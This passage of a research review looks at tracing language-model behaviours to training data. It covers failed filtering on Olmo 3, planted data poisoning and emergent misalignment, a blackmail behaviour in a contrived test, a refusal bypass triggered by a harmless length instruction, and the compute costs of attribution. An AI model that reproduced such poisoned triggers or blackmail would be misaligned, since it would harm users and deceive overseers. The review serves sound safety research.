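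The tests covered seven behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and the fine-tuned model: using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, citing ethical frameworks, giving politically liberal answers, giving answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Each behaviour was tested with 100 questions, and a language model marked the replies.

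### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Rosser and Lee scored every training example for each behaviour with four families of methods. EK-FAC estimated the example's influence on the behaviour. A *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, measured how closely the example resembled replies that show the behaviour. An activation method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activity on the example with how it had shifted activity on prompts that elicit the behaviour. A language-model judge read and rated the example.

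They removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, retrained from the same mid-trained model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. They later repeated this with 25%. Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal.

The most surprising result is that removing the 2,500 highest-scoring examples didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling". The probe appeared to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had mostly failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its scores on the other behaviours were also close to the mid-trained model's.

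In another experiment, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model on only coding problems, or on only reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours came back, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The use of bold type and the validation of feelings were weaker than with the full sample, and refusal did not increase. Refusal returned when they supplemented the coding data with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal.

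The refusal experiment comes close to measuring an interaction between sources. Coding data alone left refusal at its starting level, and coding data plus the selected examples raised it. But the experiment lacks a run on the selected examples alone. The two sources would be complementary if that run produced less refusal than the combination, whereas an equal amount would mean the coding data contributed nothing.

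They also kept the training examples but deleted the double asterisks that mark bold type. This did not reduce the share of replies with bold type.

### A positive control with a known cause

Such failures could mean that the scoring methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 benign conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

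| Method of choosing what to remove | Finance examples removed | Benign examples removed | Misaligned replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15 |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65 |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00 |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00 |

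The judge and the probe clearly can find a harmful source. EK-FAC did little better than chance. The gap of 1.8 points is about one standard error, since each rate comes from 800 replies. EK-FAC removed more finance examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. The finance examples may differ a lot in how much harm they do, although seed noise could explain part of the difference in misalignment.

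The misalignment in the control almost certainly comes from a single data source, because risky financial advice also caused misalignment by itself in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. A judge that looks for bad advice will therefore do very well. A control for joint effects would need something like the German-reply mixture, where a good method would have to identify the clean number lists as well as the poisoned ones.

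### Explanations for the failed removals

One explanation is redundancy, since many parts of the fine-tuning data may teach the same habit, and deleting a tenth or a quarter of the data would still leave plenty of examples that teach it. Redundancy can also span training stages. Olmo 3's mid-training data already included Tülu 3, an earlier collection from which Olmo 3's developers adapted the fine-tuning dataset. Deleting an example from the fine-tuning sample may therefore leave a near-copy in the mid-training data.

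Rosser and Lee lean towards a different explanation, that mid-training has already formed one or more assistant personas with these habits, and almost any assistant-style data brings them out. If neither stage produces the habits alone, this is a complementary interaction between training stages. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result in a simplified mathematical setting, where a balanced pretraining mixture creates latent abilities that later training activates.

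A third possibility is that every example pushes the model slightly towards the habit. If these effects simply add up, there is no interaction, but a filter still can't do much better than random removal. When Rosser and Lee removed more and more examples for the both-sides habit, targeted and random removal lowered the score at about the same rate, which fits this explanation. The coding-only result fits it less well, unless coding problems push the model towards political opinions as strongly as conversations do.

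Some evidence suggests that mid-training is enough to produce several of the behaviours without fine-tuning. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning, so it often could not show the behaviour being measured. When the experimenters started its reasoning with the word "Okay", which is how its reasoning often begins, some behaviours rose to the fine-tuned level. For these, the apparent interaction between stages comes mostly from how the behaviour is scored. Bold type, refusal and validating feelings stayed clearly below that level, and coding data also failed to bring out these three fully.

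Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model from before mid-training. It needed four times as much training to behave like an assistant, but then showed mostly the same behaviours, so mid-training isn't necessary for most of them. For the two behaviours they retested, filtering worked somewhat better than it had with the mid-trained model, especially for validating feelings at 10%. Training on a narrow slice of the data also fell further short of training on the full sample. One would expect both changes if mid-training supplies part of the behaviour, though the longer fine-tuning may have contributed.

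Comparing eight models would separate the explanations much better. An investigator could take one model with mid-training and one without, and make four versions of each: one with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on coding data, one on chat data and one on both.

| Explanation | Interaction | Expected rise in the behaviour score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant fine-tuning sources | Negative, between sources | Either source alone gives nearly the full rise, from both starting models |
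| Habit formed in mid-training | Positive, between stages | Either source alone gives nearly the full rise, but only after mid-training |
| Thinly spread effects | None | Each source gives part of the rise, and the parts add up |

The model without mid-training should be trained on ordinary text for as many tokens as the other model gets in mid-training, so that both receive the same amount of training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses this kind of control with models of up to a billion parameters. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) studies reasoning ability by testing every combination of its pretraining and fine-tuning datasets. An investigator could use either design to study an unwanted behaviour.

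#### Objections from readers

One reader of Rosser and Lee's post called its title slightly misleading, and Rosser and Lee agreed that their work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another noted that much of Olmo's mid-training data resembles its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee agreed, and said this was why they had repeated key experiments from the earlier model.

A reader who had studied the hidden transfer of traits suggested that faint cues throughout the text strengthen a whole persona, including its other habits. This would combine the mid-training explanation with thinly spread effects. One of the authors accepted this as a reasonable hypothesis for the Olmo results. The reader's own experiments involved a hidden preference for Catholicism, and there the author suspected that a real expert would notice that every document slightly favoured Catholicism.

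The bold-type result drew the most damaging objection. A reader attempted a quick replication with help from the AI model Claude and found that removing bold type from the right data, not only from the coding examples, did reduce it in the answers. The reader also found that the mid-trained model used bold type in 69% of replies when prompted in the standard chat format, whereas the original experiment had found a rise from 29% to 96%. The reader warned that the replication could be subtly wrong, but until someone settles the matter, the bold-type experiment is weak evidence that editing the data can't work.

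### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Related experiments do show a joint effect. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data, paired with either Olmo's original answers or new ones written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model tended to doubt that the year was really 2026 only when it was trained on Gemini's answers.

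They then singled out the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date, and varied those answers separately from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Original | Yes |
| Removed | Original | No |
| Removed | Gemini | Yes |
| Original | Gemini | No |

Gemini's date answers are enough to cause the confusion, and so are its other answers when the date prompts are missing. Because the two groups are redundant, filtering out the date prompts had almost no effect. Replacing Gemini's date answers with the original ones worked because the original answers trained the model to respond to dates differently, and this outweighed the influence of the remaining Gemini answers.

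The Google DeepMind researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, with 540 prompts that led to role-play. The results are preliminary, and the yes-or-no table doesn't show how the rates varied. When they replaced randomly chosen answers, for example, date confusion rose smoothly with the share written by Gemini. They also point out that attribution methods usually simulate removing small amounts of data, so these methods don't suit behaviours that any large enough subset of the data can cause.

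Whether examples are removed or replaced matters for attribution as well as for retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) deletes, upweights or rewrites the same 1,600 examples out of 64,000 from the Tülu 3 mixture, which separates the effect of the treatment from the effect of which examples were chosen. To find interactions, an investigator could apply the same treatments to two groups of examples, separately and together.

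### Unplanned behaviours that filtering can reduce

Filtering a real mixture can also change behaviours other than refusal. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. After the model was trained on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, adding a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words" sometimes made it comply with a harmful request that it otherwise refused.

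One study measured how a model's internal activity changed between refusing and complying, then ranked the training pairs by how closely they pushed the model in the same direction. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with compliance as the preferred reply and refusal as the rejected one. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful replies by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies instead cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. The method outperformed a gradient-based one and a language-model judge.

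Filtering probably worked here because a recognisable group of examples taught the behaviour, and the model hardly showed it before that stage. But the mislabelled pairs may not be the only cause. The same dataset contains pairs that correctly prefer refusal, and these might confine compliance to requests with an added instruction. In Clarke and colleagues' finance experiment, clean data similarly restricted misalignment to prompts with a trigger. Retraining once without the correct pairs and once without either kind would show whether the two groups interact.

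*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists interactions between datasets among the causes of unplanned behaviours in a model trained on Tülu 3. It gives the example of a coding dataset with unusually formal prompts, which could teach a model to treat formal language as a request for code. This should be less likely if the other datasets contain plenty of formal questions about other subjects, because formality would then be a poor clue that the user wants code. The paper's tracing tool looks for a feature of the prompt that the training data links to the behaviour, so it would probably lead an investigator to the coding dataset but not to the informal datasets that made formality a reliable clue.

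*Concept Influence* measures an example's influence on a direction in the model's internal activity, such as one associated with "evil" replies, instead of on a particular answer. In its controlled tests, each dataset was half benign and half harmful. With insecure code as the harmful half, a model trained on the full mixture had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while one trained on just the most influential examples scored about ten times as high. The benign half may have suppressed the harmful half's effect, which would be an interaction. However, the selected examples were also the most harmful ones, which could explain the higher score without any interaction.

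The same paper includes a test on a real collection of over 10,000 human-written conversation trees. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised a measure of instruction-following from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5% of the data that a simple activation-based filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following with an evil score of 0.8. The other 95% was therefore redundant for learning to follow instructions. Part of the safety gain may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount used.

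The experimenters avoided the newer Qwen2.5 for this test because it already followed instructions well, probably as a result of mid-training. Avoiding it makes the effect of the fine-tuning data easier to measure, but prevents the test from detecting the interaction between training stages that Rosser and Lee suspect.

### Influence scores and the timing of an ability

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide some of the best evidence that influence scores can identify useful pretraining examples. They studied *induction heads*, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, in small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated each training sample's influence on particular heads using EK-FAC, restricted to the parameters of those heads. They then retrained the models through the period in which the heads form.

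Ignoring the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or weakened them for a time. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX or strings of meaningless characters.

The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the experimenters had removed or duplicated the influential samples. They continued to develop even when training ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period studied. Chen and colleagues conclude that the final strength is a collective property of the training data, while the influential samples mainly affect how quickly the heads develop. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had likewise found no small subset of examples that was critical to learning a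 concept.

An investigator who removes the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on when they measure the behaviour. The Olmo experiments measured behaviour only after fine-tuning, so they could have missed examples that made a behaviour appear earlier without changing its final strength.

The Pythia experiments show redundancy among samples in general, but not between particular sources. To test for redundancy between LaTeX and XML, the experimenters would have had to remove each separately and then both together. The experiments could also have missed complementary sources. An induction head relies on an earlier component that tracks the previous token, but Chen and colleagues count only a sample's direct influence on the head itself. If one source helped form the earlier component and another helped form the head, the head's scores would leave out the first source's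 contribution.

### Comparison with simpler baselines

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on selecting training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best at everything. When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on data chosen by either of two gradient-based methods, it scored slightly below the average of three random selections on all three target tests. Selecting data by a weighted similarity of internal activity matched or beat that average. Attribution was more useful for tracing facts after the researchers changed names in the training text so that a keyword search could no longer match the answer. With Pythia-1B, the best gradient-based method recovered 50% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 31% for keyword search.

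The toxicity test is the most relevant to joint effects. The experimenters hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign ones, then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a method that ranks every unsafe example above every benign one.

| Method | Benign data only | With safe look-alikes |
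| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of internal activity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradient similarity), Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods mistook many of the look-alikes for unsafe examples, while the safety classifier mistook few. This is a weakness for a developer who wants to delete toxic text. But the benchmark counts every flagged look-alike as an error, regardless of what it contributes to the model's behaviour. In the German-reply experiment, the clean lists also closely resembled the poisoned ones, and they were half of the cause. A method that found both kinds of list would score worse on a benchmark like this than one that found only the poisoned ones.

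Jiao and colleagues retrained a model without 30 examples flagged by LESS and found that it was safer, but this tested the flagged examples only as a group. To find out whether look-alikes contribute to a behaviour, an experimenter would have to remove them both alone and together with the unsafe examples.

### Judging attribution by pretraining decisions

In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about what to train on next. They think a ranking of documents has limited value because it applies to one training run. They say attribution should identify properties of useful data that developers can turn into selection rules. Developers should then test those rules on new text against methods that use fewer resources, with the same total budget for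 each approach. They accept that their position fails if the rules don't outperform those methods.

They illustrate the problem with a study that used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The researchers then suppressed small clusters of tokens during pretraining, about 2% of the total, instead of removing whole documents, and toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Filtering can therefore fail because the pieces of data removed are too large, even when the effect doesn't come from an interaction. Rosser and Lee removed whole examples, so this could explain some of their results too, but not why coding data brought the habits back.

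A practical comparison of selection rules wouldn't normally reveal which sources interact. A rule could perform well because it favoured a good combination of sources, without anyone recognising that the combination mattered, or perform badly because the test corpus lacked one of those sources. But Matlin and colleagues define the value of a data change as the change in a score given the current model, the rest of the mixture and the remaining training budget, which allows for interactions. A developer could therefore estimate the interaction between sources A and B by measuring the value of adding A with and without B in the mixture. They could estimate an interaction between training stages by measuring the value of adding A from a checkpoint before mid-training and from one after it.

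## Cost and reliability at frontier scale

Measuring an interaction means training a model again without some of its sources, and a single training run at the frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours and cost about $490 million. The estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 is the largest training run of publicly known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year, so some newer models have probably cost more.

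### Costs in units of one training run

The table gives the cost of each method for a mixture of ten sources, on top of the original run.

| Method | Extra cost in full training runs | At Grok 4's estimated price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out each source | 10 | $4.9 billion |
| Leaving out every pair as well | 55 | $27 billion |
| Every combination | 1,022 | $501 billion |
| Computing a gradient for every training example | about 1 | $0.5 billion |
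| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | close to 0 | very little |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | about 1 | $0.5 billion |

The retraining rows assume one seed per mixture and a fixed training length. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, would need about five months for the ten single removals, more than two years to do the pairs as well, and 41 years for every combination. If the ten sources were equal in size and runs became shorter whenever one was missing, these three sets would take as much compute as 9, 45 and 511 full runs. Using eight seeds per mixture would multiply the compute by about eight.

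A frontier developer could perhaps afford the single removals, but they would displace much other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for released models. Repeating those runs ten times would have used up the year's research compute. Budgets have grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that presumably went on serving customers.

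Experiments on later training stages take much less compute. Olmo 3's second stage used 100 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in the first. If an investigator divided the second-stage data into ten sources and restarted from the end of the first stage each time, leaving out each source and each pair of sources in turn would take about 90% of the compute of the original pretraining run.

### Gradients, curvature and storage

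Gradient methods avoid retraining, but scoring a whole corpus still takes about as much compute as one training run. Training computes a gradient for every piece of text, and scoring has to compute them again with the finished model.

Published timings are consistent with this. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) needed 72 hours on one H200 chip to process 2.2 million fine-tuning examples with Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. They cut each example to at most 1,024 tokens, for a total of at most 2.25 billion. At that pace, the 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data would take at least 190,000 chip-hours. Pretraining itself took roughly 200,000 to 460,000 chip-hours, based on the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token and Denain and Wu's assumption that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed.

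Storing the gradients of training examples also takes a lot of space. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that an example's gradient is as large as the model, because it has one number for each parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 32 gigabytes per example at four bytes per number.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model of that size on 365 million passages of web text. Saving every full gradient would have taken about 12 million terabytes. Their method, TrackStar, uses random projections to compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which reduced the total to 87 terabytes. That is still more than a hundred times the size of the text. At the same compression, an index of Olmo 3's pretraining data would fill about 3,200 terabytes.

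LoRIF compresses the gradients further. Earlier methods such as LoGRA reduce a layer's gradient to a small grid of numbers, for example 32 by 32, and store all 1,024. LoRIF stores one column and one row whose product approximates the grid, which takes only 64 numbers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a simplified version of this format to trace a loss of safety back to training data. The approximation is crude and, for Olmo 3, keeps only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the compressed gradient. But it saves enough space to use much larger grids, which more than make up for the loss.

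An investigator can also save storage by recomputing the training gradients for every new batch of questions, as EK-FAC does. The table compares the options on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, based here on retraining on random halves of the data.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage for gradients or curvature | Time for 487 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
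| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds |
| Gradient similarity without curvature | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |

Before computing any scores, EK-FAC took seven hours to fit its approximation of the curvature. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that this step takes the same time however many questions the investigator asks, so it is only worthwhile for computing many scores.

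In-Run Data Shapley appears to need little extra compute compared with the other methods in the cost table, because it reuses calculations that training performs anyway. Wang and colleagues found that the first-order version ran almost as fast as ordinary training of GPT-2 small, and that the second-order version took about twice as long. However, the developer has to choose the test questions before training starts. Someone who discovers a strange behaviour after the model's release would have to retrain the model or approximate the scores from saved checkpoints. If the model was trained with Adam, the developer also has to use the later Adam version of the method or assume that SGD is a close enough approximation.

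### The largest published applications

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues point out that this study and later ones on models with billions of parameters searched only a small sample of the pretraining text, for fewer than 100 model outputs.

TrackStar searched the entire pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model for about 5,400 facts. Its ten highest-scoring passages included one that stated the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for keyword search. But when Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those from keyword search.

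Some of the high-scoring passages probably had an effect only in combination with other text. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. That helps only if the model has learned elsewhere that people in Amsterdam speak Dutch. TrackStar's score for the passage doesn't show whether the model combined the two facts, or which other passages were involved.

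The same study shows that success in a small test may not carry over to a large one. An earlier method called TRAK did fairly well at picking the right sentence from about 300 candidates, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40 (a perfect method would score 1). When Chang and colleagues had it search 19.6 million sentences, the figure fell to 0.001. Much of the failure came from details that mattered little in the small test, such as not scaling the gradients to equal length.

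LoRIF has been used on the largest model since then, Apertus-70B, where it scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Building the index took up to 200 hours on two H200 chips. Li and colleagues' LoRIF paper leaves tests on full pretraining corpora to future work.

HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) is closer to source-level attribution. It sorts Olmo 3's pretraining documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and gives each group the average TrackStar score of about 10,000 documents sampled from it. The whole project used about 37,000 H200-equivalent GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $55,000 to $110,000 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip. That is about a tenth of the cost of pretraining the model, although the sampled documents contained only about 0.2% of the tokens. A realistic attribution project can therefore use far more compute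 than a single pass over its data.

The attribution scores linked a test of social reasoning to literature and to conversational formats such as customer support. To check this, the researchers made the model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents in each topic. Its result on the social-reasoning test fell by a median of 1.6 points more than when it unlearned 1,000 random documents from the same topic. On three other tests, the effect was weaker, absent or reversed. Unlearning documents from two groups separately and then together could be a way to look for interactions, though the usual doubts about unlearning would apply.

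### Scoring whole groups

An investigator who needs only ten scores can avoid most of the storage. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) computes one gradient per group of examples instead of one per example. This made influence functions and similar methods up to 10 to 50 times faster on small models.

The speed-up comes from processing a group's examples together, so it would be smaller for sources with billions of documents, which have to be split into many batches. For these sources, the calculation still takes about as much compute as one training run. Storing ten uncompressed gradient totals, one per source, takes only 320 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 87 terabytes for TrackStar's compressed gradients. These totals would also make it practical to compute Heo and colleagues' pair terms.

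Random sampling can also reduce computing time, because the average gradient of a few thousand documents is a reasonable estimate of the source's average. Sampling fails when a few unusual documents cause the behaviour. The average group in Capabilibara contains about 2.2 million documents. If a group of that size held the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a sample of 10,000 would include about one poisoned document.

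Group scores also hide opposing effects within a group. If half of a web crawl raises a behaviour score by 30 points and the other half lowers it by 30, the crawl scores zero. With only one total per source, the investigator can't tell which documents were responsible.

### Small models as stand-ins

Most researchers who can't afford to retrain a large model retrain a small one and hope that the data affects both in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets and compared the models' losses on six collections of test text. Six of the datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or arXiv papers, and automatic data selection produced the other four.

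The losses of a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest model, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the largest model's losses on four test collections, 89% on a fifth and 65% on the reading test SQuAD. Models trained with 370 times less compute were less reliable on SQuAD and on the trivia test TriviaQA. Small models could be informative even when their answers were no better than guesses, because their losses still changed with the training data. An investigator should therefore measure the probability a model assigns to the behaviour as well as how often the behaviour occurs.

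None of this shows that small and large models have the same interactions. Training on Wikipedia alone and on arXiv alone gives v(A) and v(B), but the interaction also depends on v(AB). In the following invented example, a small model predicts the large model's separate effects exactly.

| Model | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
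| Large | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Each source alone has twice as large an effect on the large model as on the small one, and B has a larger effect than A in both models, whether the investigator trains on one source or leaves one out. But the sources are complementary in the small model, where their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and additive in the large one.

Real models do differ in this way. Gemma learned to reply in German from enough poisoned data alone, and Qwen did not. The difference may also depend on scale. In Heidari and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, two groups of examples were complementary early in training and redundant later. If a small model resembles a large one earlier in training, the interaction between two groups could have the opposite sign in the small model.

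Reducing the amount of data causes another problem, because a small run can match the original number of poisoned documents or their share of the data, but not both. If an investigator shrinks every source to a hundredth of its size, only two or three of Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents remain and the behaviour disappears. Keeping all 250 makes them a hundred times more common, which could also matter, because the rate of German replies depended on both the number of poisoned lists and their share of the data. It would be sensible to estimate the interaction at two or three small sizes first, and trust the estimate only if it stays about the same.

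Attribution results can also change with model size. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's high-scoring passages were more likely to state the relevant fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. *Under the Influence* (2026) suggests something similar for grammar, where larger models may draw on related constructions for some patterns but not others. Attribution on a small model could therefore lead an investigator to a different kind of document than attribution on a larger one.

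### Sources of error

*Under the Influence* also shows how hard it is to isolate single examples. Interactions between examples played a considerable role even though the study focuses on facts and grammatical patterns that should depend on specific training examples. The study computed influence scores for only one seed because of the computation required. Such scores are known to vary between seeds, so two scores from a single model could differ by chance alone.

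The choice of checkpoint also matters. A model that learned a common fact early in training may have almost no gradient left for it at the end. Chang and colleagues suspect this is one reason TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones. A source from which the model learned something early could get a low score for the same reason.

Errors in the curvature can be large. In the tests on GPT-2 small, leaving out the curvature reduced the accuracy from 0.312 to 0.058. When a method includes it, the investigator still has to choose the damping, a constant added to the curvature to keep its inverse stable. A common choice is 0.1 times the average curvature, but the public LoRIF code uses 0.5 because this was more stable.

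Damping reduces influence most in directions that little of the training data affects. Suppose the average curvature is 1 and the curvature in one direction is 0.01. Raising the damping from 0.1 to 0.5 divides the influence in that direction by 4.6, but in an average direction by only 1.4. A behaviour that depends almost entirely on one unusual source is likely to lie in a low-curvature direction, so its score may depend more on the damping than on the data.

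The standard formulas assume a fixed set of training examples, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts at a task. If source A had been missing from pretraining, the model would have made different attempts later and learned different things from the same maths problems. An influence function that treats the recorded attempts as fixed leaves out this part of A's effect. Retraining without A includes it, provided the investigator also repeats the reinforcement learning.

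#### Checking the scores

Retraining is the obvious way to check these scores, but researchers have done it only for models much smaller than frontier models. *STRIDE* uses 256 subsets of pretraining data to test its scores on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 18.2 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, Grok 4 took about three million times as much compute as one run of that size. GRASP's tests used an even smaller model, and Min and colleagues caution that larger models or very different mixtures may not behave the same way.

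Fine-tuning is easier to check. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* removes the most influential fine-tuning examples and retrains models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

For larger models, researchers instead use the *tail-patch* test, in which the model takes one extra training step on retrieved passages, as in the work of Chang and colleagues. On GPT-2 small, its results closely followed those of retraining for all the gradient-based methods in the LoRIF paper, which is useful evidence that the test can compare methods.

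However, a single training step is a poor test for interactions because it changes the model so little that the effects of two examples almost exactly add up, even if large amounts of the same data would be strongly complementary. In the German-reply experiment, one more step on clean number lists would probably do almost nothing, because the model has already seen 100,000 of them. A method that correctly identified the clean lists as necessary would therefore get no credit for it.

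### Who can run these methods

Influence functions need the model's parameters and its training data. Retraining also needs the training recipe, and restarting from a checkpoint needs the optimiser's saved state. In-Run Data Shapley is practical only for whoever trains the model. Outsiders have none of this access to a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they can test whether it shows a behaviour but can't trace that behaviour to combinations of sources.

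Independent researchers therefore work mostly with models whose developers publish the training data as well as the parameters, such as Olmo 3 and Apertus. Even then, cost limits what they can do. The LoRIF researchers used published 7- and 70-billion-parameter models because they didn't have the resources to train their own.

Frontier laboratories seem to have published little in 2025 and 2026 about using attribution on their own released models. The clearest exception, Google DeepMind's work with the base model of Gemini 3 Flash, relied on retraining instead of influence scores. Laboratories may well do more internally.

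### A budget for ten sources

Suppose an investigator has access to everything and wants to know which of ten pretraining sources produce a behaviour. The investigator uses a small model trained with 1/175 of the full model's compute. That ratio worked well for Khaddaj and colleagues, though their large model was much smaller than the full model here. Seed noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the investigator wants to detect effects of about 10 points.

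| Step | Runs | Cost in full training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train on the full mixture, eight seeds | 8 small | 0.05 |
| Leave out each source, four seeds each | 40 small | 0.23 |
| Test the pairs among three flagged sources | 36 small | 0.21 |
| Test the other seven sources for redundancy | 50 small | 0.29 |
| Confirm one interaction at a tenth of full size | 12 larger | 1.20 |
| Total | 146 | 1.98 |

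The runs on the full mixture show whether the small model has the behaviour and how much the score varies between seeds. Leaving out each source in turn then flags the ones that matter individually. The table assumes there are three. Removing each pair of these sources, with eight seeds per pair, takes 24 runs. The other 12 runs bring each of the three single removals up to eight seeds.

The seven unflagged sources could still matter if they can replace one another. To test this, the investigator first leaves out all seven together, using eight seeds. Unused text from the three flagged sources should be enough to keep the training length the same, because the small runs use only a fraction of each source. If the score hardly changes, the seven are probably irrelevant and the investigator can stop. If it falls, the investigator leaves out each of the 21 pairs among the seven, with two seeds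 each. This would detect an interchangeable pair if removing both sources lowered the score by at least 12 points or so. If no pair stands out, the cause could be three or more interchangeable sources, or several effects that are each too small to detect.

The interaction that looks most important then needs to be tested at the larger scale with the usual four mixtures, treating any interchangeable sources as one. With three seeds per mixture, the standard error is 5.8 points, so this step can confirm an interaction of 16 points or more but not one of 10 points.

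The whole plan uses about as much compute as two full training runs. Leaving out each source and each pair of sources once at full size would take 55 runs. For a model like Olmo 3 7B, the plan would cost roughly $1.1 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 25% of peak speed. For a model the size of Grok 4, it would cost about $960 million, and each of the plan's small runs would use about 12 times as much compute as all of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining.

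The plan works only if the small model shows some sign of the behaviour. If the reduced data contains too few examples to teach the behaviour, as 400 poisoned lists were too few for Qwen, the first eight runs will show nothing. The investigator will then have used 5% of the compute of a full training run to learn that the search must start with a larger model or more of the data.
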